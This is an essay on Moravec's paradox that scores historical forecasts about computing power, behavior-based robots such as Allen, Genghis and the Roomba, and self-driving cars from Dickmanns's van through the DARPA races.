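The usual wording of the paradox comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year ..." in perception and mobility. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky remarked that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", which explains why people misjudge the difficulty of seeing but not why it is difficult. Rodney Brooks argued that perception and movement had taken up most of evolution's time, so reasoning was probably simple by comparison. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the idea in *The Language Instinct* (1994): "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", though his easy problems included answering a question, which doesn't require a body.

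All this contains at least four claims, though people tend to quote it as one idea. Some of the claims could be true without the others.

One of Moravec's claims is an observation about the programs of the time. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that programs for pure reasoning did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks. His university had built two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but robotics could have produced only "a complex and unreliable machine" for finding and moving the pieces. The observation was accurate, but it compares reasoning in a closed domain with perception in an open one. Reasoning programs also failed outside their domains, and Moravec noted that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Perception already worked on some narrow tasks, since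 machines had by then been reading specially printed digits for over thirty years.

Moravec also claimed that perception needs enormous computing power and that early robots had almost none. In 1991 he estimated that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

Moravec explained the difference through evolution. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection made large parts of the brain very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and on this account people are not very good at it. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that this resolved the "apparent paradox".

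The last claim is a rule for predicting which jobs machines will take next. Pinker stated it most plainly when he predicted that stock analysts, engineers and parole board members would be in danger, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. This rule does not follow from the other three claims. If weak computers were the main obstacle, perception should stop being especially hard once computers are fast enough. Moravec expected this and tried to calculate when it would happen.

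### The estimate of 1976

Moravec first wrote up his argument in 1974, after finding that the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was far too slow at comparing two camera views. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) contains the calculation.

About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, so Moravec treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million pixels. The visual cortex is roughly a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He therefore assumed the brain applies a thousand operations to each picture. At ten pictures a second, that comes to 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million pixels.

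On the PDP-10, a carefully written program took at least ten seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million. At that rate, a picture of a million pixels would take 160 seconds, so matching human vision would take 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s. Moravec lowered this estimate to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

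The PDP-10 figure is based on experience, but the figure of a thousand operations is much less reliable, because it assumes that the whole cortex works like the retina and that a computer would have to do the job in the same way.

Moravec used a different method to estimate the computing power of the whole brain. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off every thousandth of a second, they produce up to 40 trillion bits a second. He credited the PDP-10 with at most 8.5 million bits a second and rounded the ratio down to a million. A million PDP-10s would execute about 10¹² instructions a second.

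Moravec compared AI to early aviation, where builders with weak engines had to get every detail of the wing right. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that a million dollars would buy computing power equal to a human brain's by 1986.

### McCarthy's reply

His supervisor, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field was short of ideas. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy answered the essay within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the computing power. He believed that well-programmed computers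 of the day could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision, but he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase in power.

Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued that if Moravec knew how to make a computer see by brute force, he could demonstrate it on a single picture and worry about speed later. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

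Nobody could have passed that test in 1976, so McCarthy was right that ideas were missing. The essay does contain a partial answer. Nobody can try many methods when each picture takes 44 hours, but faster machines let people try many and keep the ones that work.

The neural network that transformed object recognition in 2012 supports each man on a different point. Once trained, it needs about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations to label a photograph. A machine doing a million operations a second could finish in under half an hour, given enough memory, so a slow computer could have recognised objects with the right program. But finding the network's connection strengths took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the same machine about 15,000 years.

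Moravec later conceded in *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) that existing computers might be able to run a humanlike program, but he thought that writing one might be "superhumanly difficult". In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said he still believed that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought".

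### A rising requirement and a falling price

For *Mind Children*, Moravec started again from the retina, the best-understood part of the visual system. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) and the 1999 article use the same method. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions, ten times a second. A program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

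In 1988, Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by comparing numbers of neurons, which gave 10¹³ operations a second. Ten years later he compared weight instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. A brain of 1,500 grams is 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing tissue, which gives 75 million MIPS. He rounded this up to 100 million, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. His estimate had grown a hundredfold since the 1970s without any new measurement of how much computing thought requires.

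Moravec found some support in chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he thought Garry Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But only the match result suggested that fraction for Kasparov, so the comparison was hardly a test.

The dates are easier to check than the requirement:

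| Forecast made | Operations per second | Price and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million, 1986 | By 2004: up to 18 years late |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, in about 20 years | Late 1996: met |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million, before 2010 | By 2004: met |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000, by 2030 | About 2020: ten years early |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000, about 2025 | About 2025, on a generous count |

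Moravec's forecast for 1986 failed badly. In the mid-1980s a one-MIPS workstation cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a million dollars bought at most a hundred of them, not the million he had forecast. He had expected computing per dollar to rise a thousandfold in ten years. By his later figures, it doubled every two years in the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s, which comes to a 64-fold rise over the ten years.

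For *Mind Children*, Moravec plotted the price of computing since the start of the twentieth century and extended the curve. *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), a document in McCarthy's files which he may have written, complained that the manuscript had "too much computer history". The book's best forecast was based on that history. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations a second. In 2020 games consoles costing $500 reached about the same speed.

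The last row of the table depends on what counts as an operation. In 2025 a $600 graphics card could perform more than 100 trillion operations a second at the low precision that neural networks use. Reaching that rate at ordinary precision required a $2,000 card, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, not counting the rest of the computer. Both cards' rates are peak figures for specialised chips, whereas Moravec counted general-purpose instructions. Even so, Gwern (2026) reasonably calls Moravec's hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*.

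### The robots

Moravec never thought that fast computers would be enough. In 1991 he described four generations of "universal" robots, which, like personal computers, would run different programs for different chores. The first generation would have the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine", and would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals and tune up particular makes of car. Later generations would learn from reward and punishment, rehearse tasks in simulation, and finally reason like people.

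Moravec repeatedly moved his dates for the first generation of robots. In *Mind Children*, he expected a general-purpose home robot within ten years. The 1991 version gave 2000 to 2010. In 1999 he wrote that by 2010 human-sized robots with minds like a lizard's would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By his October 2000 talk, he had moved them to 2020. A later version of the talk adds a simpler robot for 2015, with arms, several programs and roughly the skills of a frog.

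| Forecast made | What he expected | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | General-purpose home robot | 1998 | Not met: at least 28 years late |
| 1991 | First universal robots | 2010 | Not met: at least 16 years late |
| 1999 | Person-sized robots for simple chores | 2010 | Not met: at least 16 years late |
| 2000 | Small robot vacuum cleaners | 2005 | On sale in 2002: three years early |
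| 2000 | A vacuum cleaner that maps the home and empties itself | 2010 | On sale in 2018: eight years late |
| After 2000 | Robots with arms for several tasks | 2015 | Not met in homes: at least 11 years late |
| 2000 | Universal robots for most simple chores | 2020 | Not met: at least six years late |
| 1991–1999 | Robots with human-level intellect | 2040 | Not yet due |

The vacuum cleaners show how much easier a single chore is to automate. The first Roomba, from 2002, did not need a map because it could bounce around a room until it had covered most of the floor. Picking up what lies on the floor requires hands and some idea of what each object is. Robots have done such chores in demonstrations, but people who follow the field do not expect the wait to end soon. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will stay "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". *What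 “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, November 2026) also sets its scenario of general-purpose robots in care homes in 2036.

If Moravec's estimates were right, a lack of computing power can't easily explain this delay. His figure for a reptile's mind rose from 1,000 MIPS in 1991 to 5,000 in 1999 and tens of thousands in 2000, but good desktop computers had reached even the highest figure by about 2010. In 1999 he said it would count against him if robots still lacked some animal or human skills after computers became powerful enough to match the whole brain. Household chores may now be an example, by his own measure. He could reply that software takes time, since he allowed ten years for each generation of robots. He may also have greatly underestimated what a lizard's brain does.

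Moravec's date for human-level machines has moved too. In the preface to his 1998 book, he says that in 1988 he put it forty years away, although some readers think he was forecasting only the hardware. In 1995 he told *Wired* that robots could be as smart as people by 2040, according to Elon University's record. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that the goal was still forty years off and asked whether it would be like fusion power. Moravec replied that the hardware date had moved closer, from 2030 to about 2025. He attributed the rest to having become "conservative in my old age", and said that vigorous young developers might need less than thirty years. He planned to recalibrate after another ten years.

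Instead, he stopped publishing and lecturing a few years later. In April 2026, aged 77 and retired, he agreed to an interview at his home in Pennsylvania. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) recounts it in Chinese. He thought AI was broadly on track and would not take much longer. His newest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to live up to his hopes from the 1980s.

Neural networks had surprised Moravec. He had expected programmers to design the parts of an artificial mind and write each ability into it. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the "well publicized fads" that produce a few simple demonstrations and then bog down on real problems. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of modern neural networks, had worked on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon. Moravec told the interviewer that the networks had looked to him like a cargo cult, an attempt to copy the form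 of the brain without understanding how it worked. He also said he had not expected them to hold a convincing conversation so soon.

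## Did building robots from simple behaviors upward lead to intelligence?

Moravec expected robots to improve as computers got faster. Rodney Brooks, a doctoral student at Stanford at about the same time, came to think that robots were doing too much computing. Insects get around with tiny brains and probably don't build a detailed model of a room before crossing it. At MIT in the mid-1980s, Brooks began building robots from simple links between sensing and action, an approach researchers now call behavior-based robotics. It led to good walking machines and helped produce the robot vacuum cleaner. Brooks also hoped it would eventually lead to human-level intelligence, but so far it has not.

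### Three layers and no map

According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), the dominant view at the time was that a mobile robot needed separate systems for sensing, planning and execution, like Shakey's. None of these systems does anything useful without the others. Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, divides the control program into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behavior. The builder gets the lowest layer working, leaves it alone, and adds the next one on top.

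Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, used sonar and had three layers, which Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes:

- The avoid layer treats every sonar echo as a push away from the object, which weakens with the square of the distance. It adds up the pushes and moves the robot in the resulting direction if the total is strong enough. A separate reflex halts the robot if something is right in front of it.
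- The wander layer picks a random direction every ten seconds or so.
- The explore layer looks for distant places and tries to head towards them.

Suppose a chair stands one metre north of Allen and pushes it south with a strength of 1. With only the avoid layer running, Allen moves south. The wander layer then generates a random heading, east, with the same strength, adds the chair's push, and sends the resulting south-east heading to the motors. This message suppresses the avoid layer's message by replacing it on the same wire. If the explore layer finds open space to the north-west, its heading replaces the random one, and the sum with the chair's push points roughly west. Allen starts to go around the chair, although its program contains no description of a chair or plan for getting past one.

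The explore layer receives no signal when the lower layers change its course. It detects the change by measuring how far the wheels have turned, then sends a new heading. In later versions of the system, each suppressing message lasted only about 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending them to stay in control. If it stopped, the layers below took over again almost at once.

Brooks summed up the principle as "the world is its own best model". A stored map goes out of date when someone moves a chair, but a new sonar reading reflects the change.

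Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, which introduced the architecture in 1986, proposed eight levels of competence. The five levels above Allen's three were building a map, noticing changes, reasoning about the world to perform tasks, planning changes to it, and reasoning about how objects behave. These higher levels included the kind of planning that Shakey had started with.

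### A bet on evolution's order

In the 1990 paper, Brooks backed his argument from evolution with a timeline. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago and insects 450 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that language and reason must come fairly easily to a creature that can already move around, sense its surroundings and respond to them. He concluded that researchers should start with insect-level robots and work upward. His 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* argued that most intelligent behavior needs no central description of the world.

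Brooks's evolutionary timeline is weaker evidence than it looks. By his dates, nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish appeared. If the time evolution took were a measure of difficulty, the chemistry of cells would be the hardest part of intelligence, yet robot builders don't need to reproduce it because they can use batteries and motors.

Brooks also considered the rival view that symbols were the key invention that sped up evolution, so AI could start with them. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was a fair argument about mobile robots in 1990, but it had little bearing on programs without bodies. Brooks had given up on such programs, writing that "Typed input and output are no longer of interest."

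Brooks set no date for human-level intelligence and admitted that both sides were relying on hope. Traditional researchers hoped that clever reasoning in simple domains would extend to messy ones, while he hoped to start with simple skills in messy domains and build up to more sophisticated ones. He also listed making more than a dozen behaviors work together as a problem to solve soon.

### Kirsh's objection

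The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to *Intelligence without Representation* in the same journal issue with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991). He accepted that much activity needs no concepts. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the shapes of the pieces show whether a move is right, and a correct move never spoils a later one, so a player can succeed without planning ahead.

But Kirsh named five kinds of activity that don't work this way:

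- dealing with other agents, whose behavior one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the range of the senses
- using advice or a recipe, which someone else has written from a different point of view
- solving problems, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator
- creative activities, including much of language

A robot making tea for guests may need only simple control systems to pour and stir, but it also has to work out how many cups to bring and how to stack everything on a tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour. It can't tell from the cups in view how many people are waiting in the next room.

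Kirsh also doubted that skills built this way would transfer. If a robot finds a Coke can by its red streak and shiny curved surface, that skill won't help it much in finding a coffee cup. He concluded that any plausible household robot would have to use symbolic representations at least sometimes.

Brooks had already answered this kind of criticism in 1990. He wrote that nobody faults a medical program for being unable to climb mountains, and that an elephant has intelligence worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. He wanted the same freedom to work step by step that other researchers had. In 1991 he added that he had never rejected all representation, only the traditional kind, and pointed to Toto, a robot programmed by his student Maja Mataric.

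Toto had a map, but no central program read it. Whenever the robot recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or corridor, an unused part of its network began to stand for that place and formed links with its neighbours. When a person pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from that place through the links. When the signal reached Toto's current place, it indicated which way to go next.

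Toto's ability to return to a corridor it had visited was a good answer to the claim that such robots could not deal with anything out of sight. But Toto could not do the other things on Kirsh's list, such as following a recipe or guessing what a person would do. During the 1990s many roboticists settled on a compromise, with fast reflexes at the bottom, a planner at the top, and a program in between that chose which reflexes to run. The warehouse robots of Brooks's current company, Robust.AI, also combine reflexes with planning. They avoid people and respond when someone grabs them, but they can get their destinations from the warehouse's management software.

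### From Genghis to the Roomba

The early robots did a lot with simple hardware. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry could wander, avoid obstacles and chase moving objects, each using a single chip with 256 logic gates. Moravec estimated that matching the human retina would take 1,000 MIPS. His estimate is compatible with what the cars achieved, because each car had only four sensors, which could detect that something was near but not what it was.

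Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. The first layers of its control program made it stand up and walk without sensing anything. Later layers used force sensors to adapt to the ground, lifted the legs over obstacles, and steered towards a moving source of heat. The program had no central model of the body, or even of a single leg. Genghis was a clear success as a demonstration of insect-like walking.

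Herbert, which collected empty soda cans from offices, came closer to doing a useful job. One program found a can and parked the robot in front of it, but sent no message to the arm, which started to search when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times in tests, but it did the whole job, from searching to bringing a can back, in only one final demonstration. Its chips tended to work loose within 15 minutes.

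In 1992 Brooks moved directly from insect-like robots to humanlike ones and started work on Cog, which had a head, a torso and arms. Cog was meant to learn from bodily experience and gradually progress to more abstract tasks, until it could in some sense think. It learned to follow moving objects with its eyes, reach for things it saw and turn a crank, but it never got as far as abstract tasks or conversation, and MIT retired it in the early 2000s. Brooks has since reproduced one of his 1998 slides about humanoids, remarking that it is "pretty much the sales pitch" of today's humanoid robot companies.

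The approach did better in products. The Roomba came from iRobot, which Brooks founded with two colleagues in 1990. Vacuuming, like a jigsaw, suits simple behaviors because cleaning one patch of floor doesn't make the next harder to clean, so the first model didn't need a map. When iRobot wanted its machines to clean in neat rows or go to a particular room, it gave them maps, as Kirsh might have expected.

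iRobot also sold thousands of PackBots to the US military, which used them to search caves in Afghanistan and deal with roadside bombs in Iraq. They were useful and sturdy, but soldiers steered them by remote control, so they are weak evidence for behavior-based intelligence.

Brooks wrote in 1990 that even if he failed to convince philosophers, "our engineering approach will have radically changed the world we live in". Tens of millions of cleaning robots are a real achievement, but they have not radically changed the world. One of his more fanciful suggestions was a colony of tiny robots that would live on a television screen, draw energy from its electron beam and keep the glass clean. Nobody had built one by the time televisions stopped using electron beams.

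### The main prediction

Brooks's claim about the order of progress was wrong. Language models learned from text to converse, write programs and prove theorems, without first acquiring the skills of an insect. Most of them began with the typed input and output he had dismissed. He had also stressed that his approach was unrelated to neural networks, and in 1991 he described the enthusiasm for them as a bandwagon.

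Nobody has built a robot with the full range of an insect's abilities, let alone a mammal's, so it is hard to say whether animal-level skills would have made reasoning easy. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Genghis walked well by 1990, but in the decades since, adding layers to robots like it has not produced language or mathematics. Cog was the most direct attempt to reach that level, and it stalled far below it.

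Brooks was right about two narrower points. Hand-built symbolic models of the world proved to be a poor foundation for robots, and success in reasoning has not brought reliable physical skill. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes him as saying that embodied AI is having "its moment in the sun", in a post that revisits his 2011 paper *The Case for Embodied Intelligence*. But many of the new robot projects start with networks trained on text and images and then teach them to control arms and legs, which is the reverse of the order Brooks recommended.

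### Brooks's yearly scorecards

Brooks has been much more careful with his later forecasts. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. The table shows some that relate to perception, physical skill and intelligence.

| Forecast of January 2018 | Date given | Position in 2026 | Score |
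|---|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Large language models, 2023 | Right date, doubtful wording |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and few repeated patterns | In use in 2025 | Chatbots can recall earlier conversations but still have recognisable habits | Partly met |
| Lab robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps | Not before 2026 | No demonstration by July | Right |
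| Lab robot that takes a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | No plausible demonstration by July | Right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with free choice of stops | Not before 2032 | San Francisco, 2024, with remote help | Wrong by about eight years on a loose definition |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030–2040 | Not available | Open |

The first row shows how much a score can depend on wording. Brooks counts language models as a hit, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But they are themselves deep neural networks, so they hardly went beyond deep learning. He was harder on his prediction about the conversational agent, which he marked as too optimistic.

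He has been less consistent about taxis. He now counts services with remote helpers when judging his fifty-city forecast. By that standard, his forecast for a single city had already failed in 2024, if one overlooks some limits on where the cars will stop. He had earlier conceded that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted for 2032, but he did not mark the forecast as wrong.

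In his mid-2026 update, Brooks settled seven more predictions early, all in his favour except one spaceflight deadline, and left 19 open. Most of his correct forecasts were that something would happen no earlier than a given date. They show that he was right to distrust the schedules companies were announcing in 2018, but not that he can tell when a technology will arrive. His forecasts that something would happen by a given date are a better test of that, and some have failed. For example, he expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second did so in 2024. In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall.

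Brooks's remaining AI forecasts still follow the order of evolution. He expects no AI system with the continuous existence of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and no robot that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

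## How accurate were forecasts of self-driving cars?

Most forecasts of self-driving cars made between 1987 and 2020 were too early. In 1987 a van guided by cameras drove itself along an empty German motorway at 96 kilometres an hour, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Even the engineers who built the first vehicles were too optimistic when they predicted a wait of a decade or two, and company executives in the 2010s often predicted five years or less. Much of the delay came after cars could handle ordinary driving, while developers worked on situations that arise once in thousands or millions of miles.

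### Describing a road with a few numbers

Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, reached this speed by having the van's computers ignore most of the picture. Moravec's Stanford Cart had spent at least ten minutes on each metre. But engineers build motorways to strict standards, so Dickmanns could describe the stretch ahead with a few numbers, such as how sharply it curved and how wide the lane was. A few more gave the van's position and direction within the lane. The program updated all of them in a loop:

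1. It used the van's speed and steering angle to predict where the lane markings would appear in the next picture.
2. It searched for the markings only near those places.
3. It compared what it found with the prediction and adjusted its estimates of the road and the van accordingly.
4. It steered towards the centre of the lane.

Dickmanns and Graefe (1988) explain that the program had to analyse only the latest picture, because its estimates already contained information from earlier ones. According to *A.3.1 Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, a page on Dickmanns's website, rival systems without such a model of motion were at least ten times slower.

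The van covered more than 20 kilometres this way, but with no other traffic. A year earlier, Dickmanns (1986) had written in *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles* that the introduction of autonomous guidance was "one or two decades away". He expected the scene's complexity to be a greater obstacle than speed, and proposed starting on motorways because city streets could contain almost any object or living thing.

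By 1995 his group had a Mercedes saloon that could also follow other vehicles and change lanes. *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002) reports that it drove more than 1,600 kilometres from Munich to Odense in Denmark, about 95% of the distance without intervention. *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, also on his website, gives the longest stretch without intervention as about 160 kilometres. The car made more than 400 lane changes, but the safety driver had to start each one because this version could not see behind the car.

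The group recorded why the driver had to step in. At German roadworks, yellow lines override the white ones, and the car's black-and-white cameras could not tell them apart. Low sun blinded the cameras, and tunnels were too dark for them. The program used the point where another car touched the road to estimate that car's distance, but the Mercedes's bonnet hid this point when a car cut in very close.

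In 2002 Dickmanns estimated that more humanlike vision would need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of the mid-1990s. He did not expect that much computing power before about 2010. He had "no doubt" that machines would match the average driver in a few decades, but left the question of fully autonomous cars to the next generation. He wrote that neural networks for following roads "seem to have disappeared in the meantime", but neural networks later returned and became central to self-driving cars.

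### Learning to steer

The best-known of those networks was ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted van called the Navlab. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes a first version trained on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. This version followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. At a fork, it could favour both branches and steer back and forth between them.

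A later version learned from a human driver in about five minutes. Pomerleau describes its design in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network had an input image of 30 by 32 pixels, five units in the middle layer, and 30 outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right, for a total of 4,950 connections (960 × 5 + 5 × 30).

A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so a network that learns from one gets no examples of how to recover after drifting towards the edge. Pomerleau's program therefore shifted each picture sideways by up to 1.75 metres in either direction and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. It also kept a varied set of 200 pictures, because a long straight stretch could otherwise make the network lose its ability to take curves.

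Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove a van at up to 20 miles an hour, its top speed, for as much as half a mile, until they reached the end of the road or a difficult junction.

In 1995, Pomerleau replaced ALVINN with RALPH, the program that steered the famous drive across the United States that year. RALPH converted the camera picture into a view from above and looked for the curve along which edges were sharpest, so lane markings, ruts and oil stains could all help it find the road. Crowe and Jochem (2015) report in *Back to the Future* that RALPH steered for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The two researchers on board, Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, steered the rest and worked the accelerator and brakes for the whole trip, so the figure is not comparable with the 95% in Germany, where the computers also controlled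 speed.

Moravec linked the long drives of the 1990s to workstations that had reached 100 MIPS. More computing power certainly helped Dickmanns track other cars. But following a lane was evidently a much smaller problem than driving as a whole, since the American minivan did it with one ordinary personal computer, and all its equipment and software cost less than $20,000.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), Pomerleau recalled that the group had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. He then predicted "commercially available autonomous vehicles" in five or ten years.

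### The automated highway of 1997

While these groups worked on cars that could use existing roads, the US government was considering changing the roads. A 1991 law set a goal of operating a fully automated road or test track by 1997. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) reports that Congress did not fund the research until 1995, but that the Department of Transportation still wanted its demonstration on time.

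In August 1997, 21 automated vehicles drove 4,468 miles in total on car-pool lanes near San Diego. Eight Buicks drove only 6.5 metres apart, following magnets in the road. The close spacing was meant to fit more cars into a lane and to limit the damage if one failed, since the car behind would hit it before their speeds differed much. Carnegie Mellon's cars and buses used cameras and radar instead of magnets, which would let them share a lane with ordinary traffic.

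The organisers arranged the vehicles so that they would have room to change lanes at the right moments. One obstacle was a plastic barrel, and some of the surrounding traffic was simulated. The event met the law's goal only if a few miles of reserved lane count as a test track. The consortium had planned to build and test a full prototype by 2002, but the department turned to driver warning systems, which were expected to produce results sooner. Because funding priorities changed before the prototype could be tested, the programme provides little evidence about whether automated highways would have worked.

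### The DARPA races

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, then tried prizes. Its races improved quickly, partly because each one omitted much of ordinary driving:

| Race | Course | Finishers | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | None of 15 | Traffic, choice of route |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 5 of 23 | Traffic, choice of route |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a former air base | 6 of 11 | Pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights |

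Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest in DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge, covering 7.4 miles before misjudging a hairpin bend by six inches, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. Eight entries travelled less than a mile. The Associated Press (2004) listed stuck brakes, broken axles and faulty satellite navigation among the causes, so perception was only one of several problems.

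Sandstorm also had a lot of human help before the start. Scientific American reported that 14 "route editors" checked every metre of its path against satellite images and maps, and set its speeds.

In 2005 Stanford's car won the DARPA Grand Challenge in 6 hours and 53 minutes, according to DARPA. Three more cars finished in under seven and a half hours, within the ten-hour limit (Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*). The result surprised some veteran roboticists, who had predicted that the challenge would stand for years, but it stood for 19 months (Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder*). They were too pessimistic about a task that was hard on the machinery but let a car follow a list of coordinates and avoid mostly stationary obstacles.

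The 2007 race required cars to obey traffic rules, queue at junctions and merge into traffic that included other robots and cars driven by people. Carnegie Mellon won, and six cars finished (DARPA 2014). In 2009 Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the project that became Waymo.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns, 1986: autonomous guidance in one or two decades | 2006 | Steering assistance on sale by about 2001: met. Driver free to look away in traffic jams: 2021, 15 years late |
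| Pomerleau's group, 1995, as recalled in 2015: full autonomy in 10–20 years | 2015 | Driverless taxis, 2020: five years late |
| US law, 2000: a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Not met: at least 11 years late |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people can try it within five years | 2017 | With a safety driver, 2017: met. Without one, 2020: three years late |
| Pomerleau, 2015: on the market in five or ten years | 2025 | Taxis, 2020: met |
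| Ford, 2016: driverless cars in volume for ride services | 2021 | Not met: at least five years late |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Not met: at least six years late |

Congress set the military target in 2000 as a goal rather than a forecast. In 2005, Science News Explores' *Robots on the Road, Again* reported that the races were bringing the technology closer to meeting it. The law allowed remote control, so the army could have met the target without any machine perception. By 2015 the army had thousands of small remote-controlled robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, but far fewer than a third of its combat vehicles were unmanned.

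Many carmakers' promises were too vague to score. Robohub reported Hyundai's plan for a "much more autonomous car" by 2020 and noted that most carmakers gave a similar date. A car that stayed in its lane and kept its distance from the car ahead on a motorway would arguably have fulfilled Hyundai's promise.

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane have a reputation for being too pessimistic about self-driving cars. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they used driving as an example of work that would be hard for computers to take over. They doubted that anyone could write down the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. Popular accounts often treat Google's 2010 announcement that its cars had driven 140,000 miles as a refutation, although those cars had safety drivers.

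Levy and Murnane set no date, so their forecast is best judged by how long driving took to automate. Driverless cars turned left across traffic in the qualifying rounds of the 2007 race, three years after the book was published, and were deployed without a driver sixteen years after it. Their judgement about which jobs computers would soon take was sound. They were also partly right about why driving was hard to automate, because today's driverless cars depend heavily on neural networks trained on examples. But, like Dreyfus, they gave too little weight to the possibility that a machine could learn a skill that nobody could write down as rules.

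### Why each extra digit took years

American police record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles of driving. The longest stretch that Dickmanns's car drove unaided in 1995 was about 100 miles, or one five-thousandth of that. Many of the human interventions were not needed to prevent a crash, but the comparison gives an idea of how much a car that handles 95% of a trip still has to improve.

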